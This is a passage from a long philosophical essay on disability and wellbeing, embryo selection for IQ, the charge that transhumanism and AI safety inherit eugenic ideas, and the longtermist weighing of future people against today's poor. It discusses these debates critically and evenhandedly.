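In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a physical disability makes someone "physically non-standard" but does not by itself make them worse off. Hiller (2023), in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?*, quotes this definition of the *mere-difference view* and tests it against the research. Barnes allows that a disability can be bad in some respect. A deaf man cannot hear music, but he may gain a rich language and a community, so his life as a whole need not be worse. How well he lives also depends heavily on other people. On Martha's Vineyard in the late nineteenth century, where about one baby in 155 was born deaf, hearing islanders commonly used sign language too.

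Disabled people's own ratings of their lives give this view some support. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger conducted semi-structured interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent said they had an excellent or good quality of life, although most outside observers would have thought their daily lives undesirable. Both satisfied and dissatisfied people described quality of life in terms of balance between body, mind and spirit, and of good relationships with others. The interviews are good evidence that outsiders can badly misjudge a disabled person's life, but they do not show that disability makes no difference to quality of life, which would require a comparison with similar non-disabled people.

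Hiller reviewed studies that make such comparisons and concluded that disabled people in wealthy countries typically live good lives but rate them lower, on average, than other people do. In a large American survey from 1990, over two-thirds of disabled people were satisfied with their lives, but disabled people were more than four times as likely as others to be dissatisfied. The share who were satisfied fell from 86 per cent of people with slight disabilities to 49 per cent of those with very severe ones.

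In a 1978 study, 29 people with spinal cord injuries rated their past happiness at 4.41 out of 5 and their happiness about a year after the injury at 2.96. Yet many people believe that accident victims soon become as happy as they were before, and this is the study they usually have in mind. Studies that follow people for longer disagree about how far they adapt. Using German data, Richard Lucas found that, after adjusting for income and employment, people who became disabled were still half a standard deviation below their earlier life satisfaction, with no sign of recovery over time. Ricardo Pagán-Rodríguez used the same German survey and found no significant difference after five years. But he also counted people as disabled if they had reported poor health for two years running, and some of them may have regained their health rather than adapted.

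It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from the disability itself. A British study from 2020 attributed 73 per cent of the gap to social factors. Hiller warns that not every social factor is discrimination, since chronic migraines would keep someone from parties even in a perfectly fair society. Pain and poor sleep also account for part of the gap in several conditions. Hiller concludes that the mere-difference view is probably false. Barnes later said *The Minority Body* should have dealt more fully with this evidence, but she is more sceptical than Hiller that the studies agree.

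A newer study illustrates how much findings about disabled people's quality of life depend on the measure used. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (Hashmi, Keating and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,724 Australians for up to ten years, all of whom had reported a disability in 2011. About 33 per cent had a high health-related quality of life throughout and 36.5 per cent a low one, while 18.9 per cent improved from a moderate level and 11.6 per cent declined. Poorer people were more likely to be in the low group. But the index deducts points for physical limitations, so someone who cannot climb stairs scores lower however much they enjoy their life. The study also has no comparison group of people without disabilities. Its results describe how disabled people's health varies, but give little evidence of whether they are glad to be alive.

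Sceptics doubt the ratings for a different reason. *In the Literature* (2006), by a parent and patient, calls for facts about medical conditions rather than reports that may be "drenched in lemonade". It quotes a social worker who knew a group of teenagers born at extremely low weight. Many of them rated their lives highly, but she thought it "a mistake to confuse coping mechanisms with quality of life".

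Coping can hide a real loss, and people who have learned to expect little may be content with an unjust share. But everybody adapts to their circumstances, so anyone who discounts a disabled person's contentment because it came from adapting should be equally suspicious of a millionaire's. If a former runner now loves wheelchair basketball, it would be odd to tell him that his enjoyment doesn't count because it began after his accident.

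Choosing between embryos concerns disabilities present from birth, for which the evidence against Barnes is weakest. Some studies find that adults with spina bifida or cerebral palsy are as satisfied with their lives as other adults. Hiller suggests that they built their identities and preferences around the disability, whereas people disabled later have to give up things they already wanted. But children with cerebral palsy report a lower quality of life than their peers, and both conditions can shorten life. Surveys also miss people who cannot answer questions, including many with profound cognitive disabilities. Still, the best available studies do not support a parent's assumption that a child with spina bifida will grow up unhappy.

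### Three or four IQ points

Companies now sell embryo selection for intelligence. A *polygenic score* adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait or the risk of a disease. In 2025 the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were offering IVF patients such predictions of their embryos' IQs and disease risks. The *Wall Street Journal* reported prices of about $6,000 and up to $50,000.

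The expected gain is small, and anyone can work it out roughly. Let R² be the share of differences in IQ across the population that the score accounts for. The best-scoring embryo's expected advantage over the average embryo is then about

*k* × 15 × √(R²/2).

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is halved because genetic scores vary about half as much among siblings as among strangers. The number *k* measures how far the best of several random draws usually lies above the average, and is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. If the score accounts for 5 per cent of the differences in IQ, the expected gain is 2.8 points with five embryos and 3.6 with ten. If it accounts for 10 per cent, the gains rise to 3.9 and 5.2. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the scores then available.

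These are averages, and siblings typically differ by about twelve IQ points. With ten embryos and the weaker score, there is roughly a 40% chance that another embryo picked at random would have had a higher adult IQ than the chosen one. The real gain may also be smaller than the formula implies. The best-scoring embryo may fail to implant. Scores derived mainly from people of European ancestry predict less well for everyone else, and some of their apparent power comes from differences between families, which don't help in choosing between siblings.

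Even parents who accept procreative beneficence have little reason to go through IVF for a gain of this size, because three IQ points probably don't make anyone's life noticeably better. Selecting for IQ would also do little to prevent severe cognitive disability, which often results from rare mutations or extra chromosomes that other tests detect. A couple ranking ten healthy embryos by IQ is mostly choosing between ordinary children. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* notes that the expressivist objection also extends to people whose genes merely put them at a disadvantage. Any insult would therefore apply to many people. Ranking embryos by IQ also fits Hall's description better than Sandberg's imagined cures do, because nobody involved is ill and the parents are paying for a ranking of minds.

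### Cleverer people to make AI safe

Some AI-safety writers hope for much larger gains, mainly to benefit people other than those enhanced. They doubt that people with present human abilities can solve alignment before someone builds a superintelligent machine. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of such machines, and suggest making people smarter as one way to use the time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who used to work on AI safety, now promotes genetic methods for this purpose through his work with the Berkeley Genomics Project.

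The obvious difficulty with the plan is time. A child conceived at the end of 2026 would turn eighteen in 2045 and could hardly do original research much earlier. The plan therefore makes sense only if governments actually stop AI development for decades, or if someone finds a way to raise the intelligence of adults. It also requires gains far larger than three or four points, and more intelligent researchers might just as easily build dangerous machines faster.

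The proposal does not imply that intelligent people are worth more. A country that is short of surgeons can train more without ranking surgeons above their patients. On coercion, Benson-Tilsen defends what he calls genomic liberty, under which parents, not the state, decide about their children's genes. Disabled parents would then be as free as anyone else to reject the majority's idea of a good genome. This is close to Sandberg's position, except that parents would be deciding for a child who cannot consent.

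Parents' liberty would be hardest to defend if people came to believe the argument for the programme. A government convinced that a few thousand brilliant children could prevent human extinction would have a much stronger motive to pressure parents than Sandberg's health official, who wanted only to save money. It would also have less patience with parents who refused.

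## Are transhumanism and AI safety heirs of eugenics, and does it matter?

The transhumanist hope of producing cleverer people for the good of humanity resembles Francis Galton's. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, think this is no coincidence. Their 2024 paper in *First Monday* traces the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) back to British and American eugenics. Even if they are right about the history, it doesn't necessarily count against anyone who now works on AI.

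### Seven movements and one ancestor

The acronym TESCREAL, which covers seven movements, began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, Gebru and Torres explain that they kept having to list the same affiliations for each person they wrote about. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

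| Movement | Central idea | A leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go far beyond present human abilities | Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, driven by technology and free markets | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world beyond recognition | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and AIs should spread through space and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel |
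| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Improving the very long-run future is a leading moral priority | Toby Ord |

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains how Gebru and Torres connect these movements with eugenics. They drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reports about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists, from Galton onwards, tried to change a population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second wave came when genetic engineering and other technologies seemed able to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres place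 transhumanism in the second wave and treat it as the ancestor or close relative of everything else in the bundle.

They also find the same people in several of the movements, and the same promises of paradise and threats of apocalypse. They argue that the prejudices of the first wave survive, above all in a preoccupation with IQ, and that sympathetic billionaires have spent tens of billions of dollars on the bundle. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, also claims that these prejudices result in AI systems that harm marginalised groups, while companies use the language of safety to escape responsibility.

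Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop trying to build AGI and make systems with well-defined tasks instead. They argue that if a system is supposed to be able to do anything, nobody can design adequate tests of what it should and should not do.

They accept that many people who work on AGI do not share these ideologies. Their target is the drive to build AGI, though later writers have extended the charge to AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) cites the paper as a source on the intellectual roots of the AI-safety movement. Gebru, however, was most surprised by the link to Goertzel, who worked on the first book about AGI and wanted to create a "transhuman" version of AGI. His ambitions are much stronger evidence about people who want to build such a machine than about people who want to prevent it.

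### Julian Huxley

Solid evidence links Huxley to both transhumanism and eugenics. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, writing that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself". According to Globaia, which has published a digest of Gebru and Torres's paper, he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The University of Fribourg quotes his warning to a 1962 symposium that "our present civilization is becoming dysgenic", meaning that the wrong people were having children.

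Torres thinks the transhumanist ambition grew out of the eugenic one. If selective breeding could produce the best possible human beings, a eugenicist might well ask why people shouldn't go on to create something better than human. Transhumanists today still want people to take charge of their own evolution, so the two movements are continuous at least in that aim.

But More and Tom Morrow did not found the Extropy Institute, the first organised transhumanist group, until 1988. The Extropians were libertarians who wanted free individuals and markets to steer the future, whereas under the sterilisation laws officials made decisions for other people. AI safety is even further removed from Huxley. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s, but the field they later helped to create attracted many people who had never heard of him. Ideas can change each time they are passed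 on, so we can't tell from this lineage alone which of Huxley's beliefs survive in AI safety.

### "Dysgenic" pressures

One of Huxley's worries did reappear in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which listed "dysgenic" pressures among the dangers that might keep humanity from ever becoming posthuman. Bostrom noted that in some places people of high intellectual achievement seemed to have fewer children than others. If this went on long enough, he wrote, we might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species".

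Globaia's digest points out that the same paper lists nuclear war and a superintelligence takeover. This is accurate but misleading about how seriously Bostrom took the danger. In the entry, he adds that IQ scores had in fact been rising, and that human evolution is too slow to have much effect before new technology makes the question irrelevant. By contrast, badly programmed superintelligence comes fourth in his rough ranking of the ways intelligent life might suddenly end.

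In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023), Torres sees a racial meaning in the passage because white people tended to have fewer children than other groups at the time. Bostrom did not mention race in the passage. But Torres also found that Bostrom and Sandberg repeated the claim about IQ and fertility in a 2017 book chapter, citing three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. One of these compared the vocabulary scores of black and white Americans and described the scores as a good measure of general intelligence. The sourcing was careless given the subject's history, but it does not establish what either man believed about race.

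The entry would be objectionable even if it had nothing to do with race. A woman with little schooling and five children could fairly resent finding her family on a list of threats to humanity, however low it ranked.

### The 1996 email

The most notorious evidence is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old student in London. In a discussion of offensive ways of speaking, he wrote that black people are less intelligent than white people, and that he liked this blunt sentence and thought it true. He denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. He then warned that most people would hear the sentence as hatred, and used a racial slur to illustrate what they would hear.

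Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, after learning that somebody was searching the list's archives. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he calls the email disgusting and says it does not represent his views "then or now". He adds that he apologised to the list within a day of sending it. He blames unequal schooling, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive ability. He says he is no expert on whether genes contribute to such differences between groups, and leaves that debate to others.

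Torres thought the apology was mainly about public relations, complained that Bostrom had never withdrawn the claim about intelligence, and concluded that Bostrom probably still believes it. Bostrom does repudiate the whole email, including that claim. But he says nothing specific against it and leaves open whether genes explain group differences. This was a serious failing in an apology to the people he had insulted, but Torres reads too much into the omission by treating it as an admission that Bostrom still believes the claim.

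A spokesperson for Oxford University, Bostrom's employer, told the student newspaper Cherwell that the university condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and was investigating. Its findings in August were much gentler. In the passage Bostrom has posted below his apology, the university told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that it believed he was sincere.

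The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words too, but members of the movement disagreed. Some read the apology as damage control by a man who might still hold the old opinion. A black member thought slightly better of Bostrom for refusing to profess more acceptable views than his own. This support was awkward because it assumed that his real views were less acceptable.

One student's email is weak evidence about a movement. The mailing list is better evidence, because Gebru and Torres also cite messages from 1996 in which other leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Some members worried that journalists would call transhumanists neo-eugenicists or neo-Nazis, but people may fear such a label whether or not it fits.

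### Points for IQ

The paper's most telling evidence of more recent attitudes is a scoring system that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. The system, called PELTIV ("Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value"), rated people partly by IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that it subtracted points from a candidate with an average IQ of 100 and added points only above 120. It also gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change and the highest scores to people who worked on AI.

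PELTIV measured how useful someone might be to the organisation's goals, as a football scout measures speed, so it did not deny anyone's moral status. But a scout has good evidence that speed wins matches, whereas PELTIV's designers treated one test score as a guide to how much good a person would do over a lifetime. Their assumption resembles Galton's view that mental ability decides who succeeds.

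Torres also lists people in or near these movements who have relied on Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994) and well known for claiming that genes help to explain racial differences in IQ. Sandberg and Savulescu, for instance, used the book's figures on how IQ relates to poverty, crime and dropping out of school. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists admire, has argued that "dysgenics is real" but too slow to be catastrophic. Some of the other connections are weak. Torres criticizes MacAskill and Ord for appearing on the podcast of Sam Harris, who had defended Murray, but accepting an invitation to discuss charity or extinction is not evidence of agreement about race.

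### Is there a bundle?

Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* accepts that the label describes something. Yudkowsky thinks that AI will probably kill everyone and wants an indefinite pause in research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays AI will be responsible for the deaths of sick children. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will help determine the future, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread through space. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who would strike a medieval peasant as agreeing on a great deal, such as choosing rulers by vote. The name for what the two parties share is liberal democracy.

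Brennan objects that Torres mistakes the background to a debate for a creed that everyone in the debate accepts. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets, and many people who work on AI have never heard of most of these movements. Torres also calls the bundle a secular religion. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

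Another part of Torres's case rests on disturbing thought experiments. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better for one person to be tortured than for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan answers that philosophers in the analytic tradition, the usual one in English-speaking universities, often use such cases to test moral principles against intuitions, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these.

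Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and to stop trying to subjugate and control nature. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated this, but taken literally, the proposal would kill many disabled people, including those who need ventilators, as well as premature babies in intensive care. Suspicion of technology can therefore harm the people whom critics of transhumanism want to protect. In their 2024 paper, however, Gebru and Torres ask only for AI systems with narrower purposes.

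Brennan is right that the bundle is not one ideology. The paper acknowledges that its ideologies drive the AGI race even though not everyone in the race believes them, which is a more careful claim than those in Torres's popular articles. However, Brennan says almost nothing about eugenics. Movements that disagree with each other can still have inherited the same prejudice, much as Protestants and Catholics shared a hostility to Jews.

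James Hughes and Eli Sennesh have replied to Gebru and Torres with a defence of left-wing transhumanism. This tradition is a problem for their label, because transhumanism, the first of the seven movements it covers, already includes opposite political programmes. More's Extropians trusted markets, while Hughes wants democratic governments to regulate enhancement and make its benefits available to all. Hughes's position is an answer to the charge that transhumanists want a master class, but a weaker answer to the charge of eugenics, because a public health service that paid for enhancement would have a reason to press it on people, like the cost-cutting official in Sandberg's example.

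### Choice, pressure and force

Transhumanists usually say that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. The movement's FAQ condemns the old programmes' coercion and their "racialist and classist assumptions". In his apology, Bostrom denies supporting eugenics in the ordinary sense and favours wide parental choice, including some enhancements. He notes that bioethicists sometimes use "eugenics" so broadly that it covers genetic screening for parents having IVF, which Britain and the United States already allow.

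Much of the dispute comes from this ambiguity. In the broad sense, transhumanists do support eugenics, but so does every hospital that offers the screening, and the word carries no accusation. In the narrow sense, which brings Carrie Buck to mind, the accusation is grave, but most transhumanists reject the policy. Critics who show only that transhumanists support eugenics in the broad sense still need to argue that the horror of the narrow sense applies to them.

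Torres tries to supply the missing step by arguing that a "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. It plausibly might. Suppose most parents in a city pay for an enhancement that helps children in examinations, and schools raise their entry requirements to match. Parents who would rather leave their children's genes alone now have to choose between their convictions and their children's prospects. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging more to cover a child whose condition a test would have detected. Nobody has forced these parents, yet the city may end up with about as few disabled children as a eugenic law would have produced.

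Market pressure is a good reason for regulation, but it is not equivalent to state coercion. Virginia sterilized Carrie Buck without giving her any way to refuse. A government can also relieve market pressure without banning the technology, for example by requiring insurers to ignore genetic tests. Education already creates similar pressure, because parents who dislike private tutoring may pay for it when everybody else does.

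The boundary between choice and compulsion is also less secure than transhumanists suggest. Savulescu once argued that moral enhancement should be mandatory. In 2012, when someone asked Yudkowsky to design a eugenics programme and "be creative", he suggested a tax or payment for each child, based on what the child would probably cost society and contribute to it. The question was hypothetical, and his answer doesn't show that he supported such a policy. But the costs he listed included health care and schooling, so the state would presumably have taxed parents of disabled children the most.

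### What an origin can prove

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, so the intellectual ancestry of AI-safety writers does not prove them mistaken. Galton developed correlation and regression while studying heredity, and medical researchers use these statistical methods today without having to accept his beliefs about breeding. Likewise, a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals would be just as dangerous even if everyone who first warned about it had been a eugenicist.

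The origin of a belief matters more when people have no other reason to hold it. Most readers who accepted Carl Brigham's ranking of races relied on his authority and had never checked his data, so they lost their reason to believe the ranking once they learned how baseless it was. Some assumptions in AI-safety thought have little support beyond seeming obvious. One, which underlies coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is that a cleverer version of a person is well placed to decide what is good for the actual person. If this seems obvious to us partly because past elites had an interest in ranking minds, its obviousness is poor evidence that it is true.

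The history of eugenics can also be a reason to check whether transhumanism and AI safety give anyone less protection or less of a say because of a low score on some measure of intellect. If the check finds nothing, the history gives no further reason to worry. Such a check might turn up PELTIV. CEV mostly passes, since it includes every living person whatever their intelligence.

Gebru and Torres make a stronger claim, that this history explains assumptions that still shape AI. They have shown that many people in these movements prize IQ, but it is harder to show that they do so because of eugenics. Academics with no interest in transhumanism prize cleverness too, and Cave traces the idea that the clever should rule back to the philosophers of ancient Greece. Torres also cites Peter Singer's defence of infanticide for some disabled newborns as an example of eugenic attitudes near the bundle,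 but Singer reached his view through an argument about moral status and animals. It is harder still to show that prizing IQ determines what companies build, because a business that wants to sell one product to every customer has a commercial motive for making it general.

One way to test whether an inherited assumption still matters is to remove it and see which arguments fail. The argument that AI could be catastrophic requires that a machine might out-plan us, but not that better planners are worth more, and it treats superior intelligence as a threat. The plan to breed cleverer safety researchers, by contrast, makes sense only to someone who believes that measured intelligence is what the field lacks.

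Gebru and Torres's own case against AGI passes the same test. If nobody can list the uses of a system, testers cannot check them all, and this is true regardless of what Julian Huxley believed. Their paper treats AGI as an imaginary system, which is dated now that general-purpose models do so much skilled work, but the spread of these models makes the testing problem more urgent.

### Replacement as "digital eugenics"

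Torres has since made an argument that depends less on ancestry. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) begins with an interview in which the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated and said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked again whether it should survive, Thiel said yes, then added that he wanted people to be able to transform their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

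Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted some human groups to prevail over others. Torres argues that transhumanists like Thiel go further and want a new species to take over. Torres calls the version that gives up biology "digital eugenics", whether by copying human minds into computers or by building AI systems to succeed us. Thiel does not belong in this category, since he told Douthat he would rather keep his body than have a program simulate him.

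Torres objects that a copied mind would not be you. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a very sophisticated form of suicide, and Torres adds that a computer could run two copies at once, although one person cannot be in both France and China. Two copies could not both be you, but a single copy might be, so people who upload themselves might survive. Either way, Sam Altman's arrangement to have a company preserve his brain for uploading is a plan for his own survival, and it doesn't require replacing anybody else.

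The evidence about AI successors is stronger. In June 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco on what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it control the future instead of humanity. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that once the same resources could give artificial creatures better lives than ours, we should choose artificial children and "engineer our extinction". Shiller's argument fits the definition of eugenics better than anything Thiel said, because it concerns who should come into existence. His proposal would end every human family line, the professor's as well as the disabled woman's. But anyone who thinks resources should go to whichever beings can live best will struggle to explain why that rule should not also apply among humans.

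Torres thinks such views are close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley, and Jacobin (2025) repeated the argument that many leaders there hold them. The evidence is individual statements and the impressions of people such as the technologist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who think it would be good to wipe people out. This shows that some people hold such views, but not how many.

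Torres also distinguishes two meanings of human extinction. *Terminal extinction* happens if our species dies out, and *final extinction* happens if it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who cares only about the second can promise to prevent "human extinction" while looking forward to a world without human beings. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk gives Torres some support, because it refers to the destruction or crippling of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and does not mention our species. But Bostrom doesn't accept just any successor. His list of catastrophes includes a superintelligence that turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills everyone, even though the machine would be intelligent and come from Earth.

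Yudkowsky is hard to classify. Torres quotes him as saying that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to create godlike beings who cared about one another and had fun. The remark shows that he does not regard the survival of the species as the highest good. The requirement of reliability matters just as much, because he believes that nobody knows how to create such beings reliably and has campaigned for an international halt to the attempt. Many others who worry about AI also oppose replacing humanity. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants natural persons to keep control of AI, and Hughes has rejected the case for machine heirs. As Brennan points out, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on what to do next than either of them is to Faggella.

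## Do the claims of the future outweigh those of the world's poor?

Someone who believes that all humans have equal moral status may still do very little for the poor. A donor might decide that the enormous number of people who could live in the future have a stronger claim on her money than people now dying of malaria. If transhumanists find ways to make people healthier and cleverer, the poor may be unable to afford them.

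### A life saved in a rich country

The dispute about the future often centers on a few sentences in Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* argues that what matters most, from a global perspective, is how we affect the course of the next millions, billions and trillions of years. If so, the indirect results of an action, which Beckstead calls ripple effects, may matter more than the immediate ones. Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The child benefits, but so do his parents, who have more free time, and later the people who benefit from his work, and the people they affect in turn. In a growing economy, these gains might compound until they far exceed the benefit to the child.

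Beckstead reasons that rich countries produce more innovation and have more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. It now seems more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal". He means important for the world as a whole, setting aside questions of justice and special obligation. He admits that he has no great confidence in his overall thesis.

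Torres has suggested that one could use these lines to show that longtermism supports white supremacy. The fullest defence is *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, which points out that Beckstead values both lives equally in themselves and that other things are not equal, because money goes further in poor countries. If saving a life costs $1 million in a hospital and $5,000 through a malaria programme, the hospital patient's life would need ripple effects 200 times as large to justify funding the hospital instead. As a graduate student earning about $20,000 a year, Beckstead himself donated thousands of dollars to fight global poverty. He also founded the first American group of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity.

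This rebuts the idea that Beckstead values rich people more for their own sake. But the claim that the passage has no clear practical consequences goes too far. Beckstead put it in a part of the thesis about why his question matters in practice, and he returned to the example later. His condition that other things be equal is also sometimes met. In a pandemic, delivering a dose of vaccine may cost much the same in Boston as in Malawi, and his reasoning would then favour Boston.

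The same reasoning also ranks people within a country. Beckstead writes that "some people are not productive members of society" and that helping them may have limited ripple effects, though he adds that it is often hard to predict who they will be. It may be quite easy to predict this for a woman with a profound cognitive disability. She would then have the lowest priority for help, despite having full moral status. Like the PELTIV scores, this ranking measures usefulness rather than worth, but that distinction would be little comfort to a patient whom a hospital turns away.

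The ripple effects do not clearly favour saving lives in rich countries. Longtermists think the gravest dangers come from new technology, and rich countries develop most of it, so saving an engineer there might bring a disaster closer. Beckstead roughly estimates that speeding up development by a year would add 100 expected years of civilisation, but accepts that someone else might calculate a loss of 100 years. People in poor countries also have more children on average, so saving lives there might add more future inventors. MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), an interview published by Yudkowsky's institute, contrasts a future dominated by conflict and poor decisions with one dominated by "altruism and wisdom". A society that let foreigners die because they were less productive would be poor preparation for the second.

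### How many people could there be?

In 2003 Bostrom calculated that settling our local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would lead to more than 10²⁹ additional human lives, in a passage that Gleiberman (2023) quotes at length in *Effective Altruism*. That number has to include vast numbers of minds running on computers. Bostrom concluded that "standard utilitarians" should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, as "priority number one, two, three and four", because a delay would lose some of the future whereas extinction would lose all of it. Critics often leave out the words about utilitarians, as the *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* complains, although Bostrom was working out what follows from a moral theory that he does not hold.

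If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) future lives. The argument therefore doesn't depend on people settling other galaxies or creating digital minds.

Beckstead allows that humanity may not last nearly so long. He thinks it reasonable to give humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for 100 trillion. Multiplying these figures gives an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 10,000 expected years of civilisation. By his reckoning, that is at least 100 times as good as making the present century go twice as well, ignoring ripple effects.

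### A thousand lives or one chance in a billion

Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. A malaria programme would certainly save 1,000 lives. A safety programme would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the safety programme saves 10 million lives in expectation (10¹⁶ ÷ 10⁹). If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the expected number is eight.

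| Lives lost if humanity dies out | Expected lives saved by the safety programme | Cut in risk needed to match 1,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (only people now alive) | 8 | 1 in 8 million |
| 80 billion | 80 | 1 in 80 million |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |

The two programmes come out equal if a trillion people are yet to be born. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, that would take less than 8,000 years. This is a short time for a species, so if the rate holds, the safety programme seems likely to come out ahead.

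But the safety programme is better only if the danger eventually passes. If humanity faced a one-in-six chance of extinction every century for ever, it would last about six more centuries on average, long enough for roughly 80 billion births. The malaria programme would then save more than ten times as many lives. So a longtermist who favours the safety programme has to believe both that the danger is high now and that it will later become very low. Beckstead recognises that a long future depends on this, and suggests that effective surveillance technology or much better political institutions might reduce the danger, but he gives no strong evidence that either will.

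Moral assumptions matter just as much. Many people think it terrible when a child dies but not when a possible child is never conceived, because in the second case there is nobody to suffer the loss. On that view, only the top row of the table counts. Beckstead spends a chapter arguing against such views, partly because they have implausible implications about extinction. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of his dissertation, he acknowledges that if we significantly relax his assumptions, including his rejection of these views, priorities such as health in the developing world "become more pressing".

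The sum also gives a tiny chance of saving a huge number of people the same value as saving the expected number for certain. Taken to its limit, this leads to what Beckstead calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finite one. A fanatic would abandon work on both malaria and AI safety for a tiny chance of eternal bliss. Beckstead finds that denying fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, and admits he has no solution. He recommends that we go on using our inconsistent principles "tastefully". This is sensible, but it means that multiplication alone can't settle the foundation's choice.

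No one can measure a change of one in a billion in the chance of extinction either. A grant for AI safety might help a company release a dangerous system sooner. If that raised the risk by one in a billion, the harm would be equivalent to 10 million deaths by the same arithmetic. The malaria programme can at least count how many children die in the villages it serves.

Finally, the people it saves have ripple effects too. A thousand people are one 8-millionth of the world's population. Suppose that everything humanity does to govern, teach, invent and keep the peace lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and that these thousand people would contribute an average share. Saving them would then lower the risk by one in 800 million, slightly more than the safety programme's one in a billion. Both figures are guesses.

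### Equal counting

Longtermists respond to the charge that they neglect the poor by saying that they count everyone equally. The *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* holds that people have the same moral worth whatever their race, gender or date of birth, and describes future people as powerless and voiceless. This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists despise the poor, but it doesn't show that the poor won't be neglected. If 10¹⁶ possible future people count equally with the 8 billion alive today, their interests will nearly always outweigh those of the living.

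Many of the poorest people depend on the money that longtermists would redirect, whereas the living rich, who in principle lose too, can pay for their own doctors. *Against Longtermism* objects to the advice that Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) offers to two imaginary people. The same considerations might lead a philanthropist called Shivani to fund AI safety instead of poverty reduction, and a graduate called Adam to become an AI safety researcher instead of a development economist. In both cases the poor lose help, although nobody has decided that they matter less.

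Another reply is that extinction would kill the poor too. That is true, and it gives a farmer in Malawi a reason to care about AI. But if her daughter will die of malaria next year without treatment, a lower risk of extinction in 2050 won't help the girl.

### The case that leaves out the future

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, defend spending on safety without relying on the interests of future people. They think a government that fully accepted the usual longtermist argument would cut pensions, many kinds of medical care, parks and culture to fund projects that reduce existential risk by tiny amounts, such as a network of sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. They also think voters would rightly vote such a government out. They therefore use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already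 apply to road safety and pollution.

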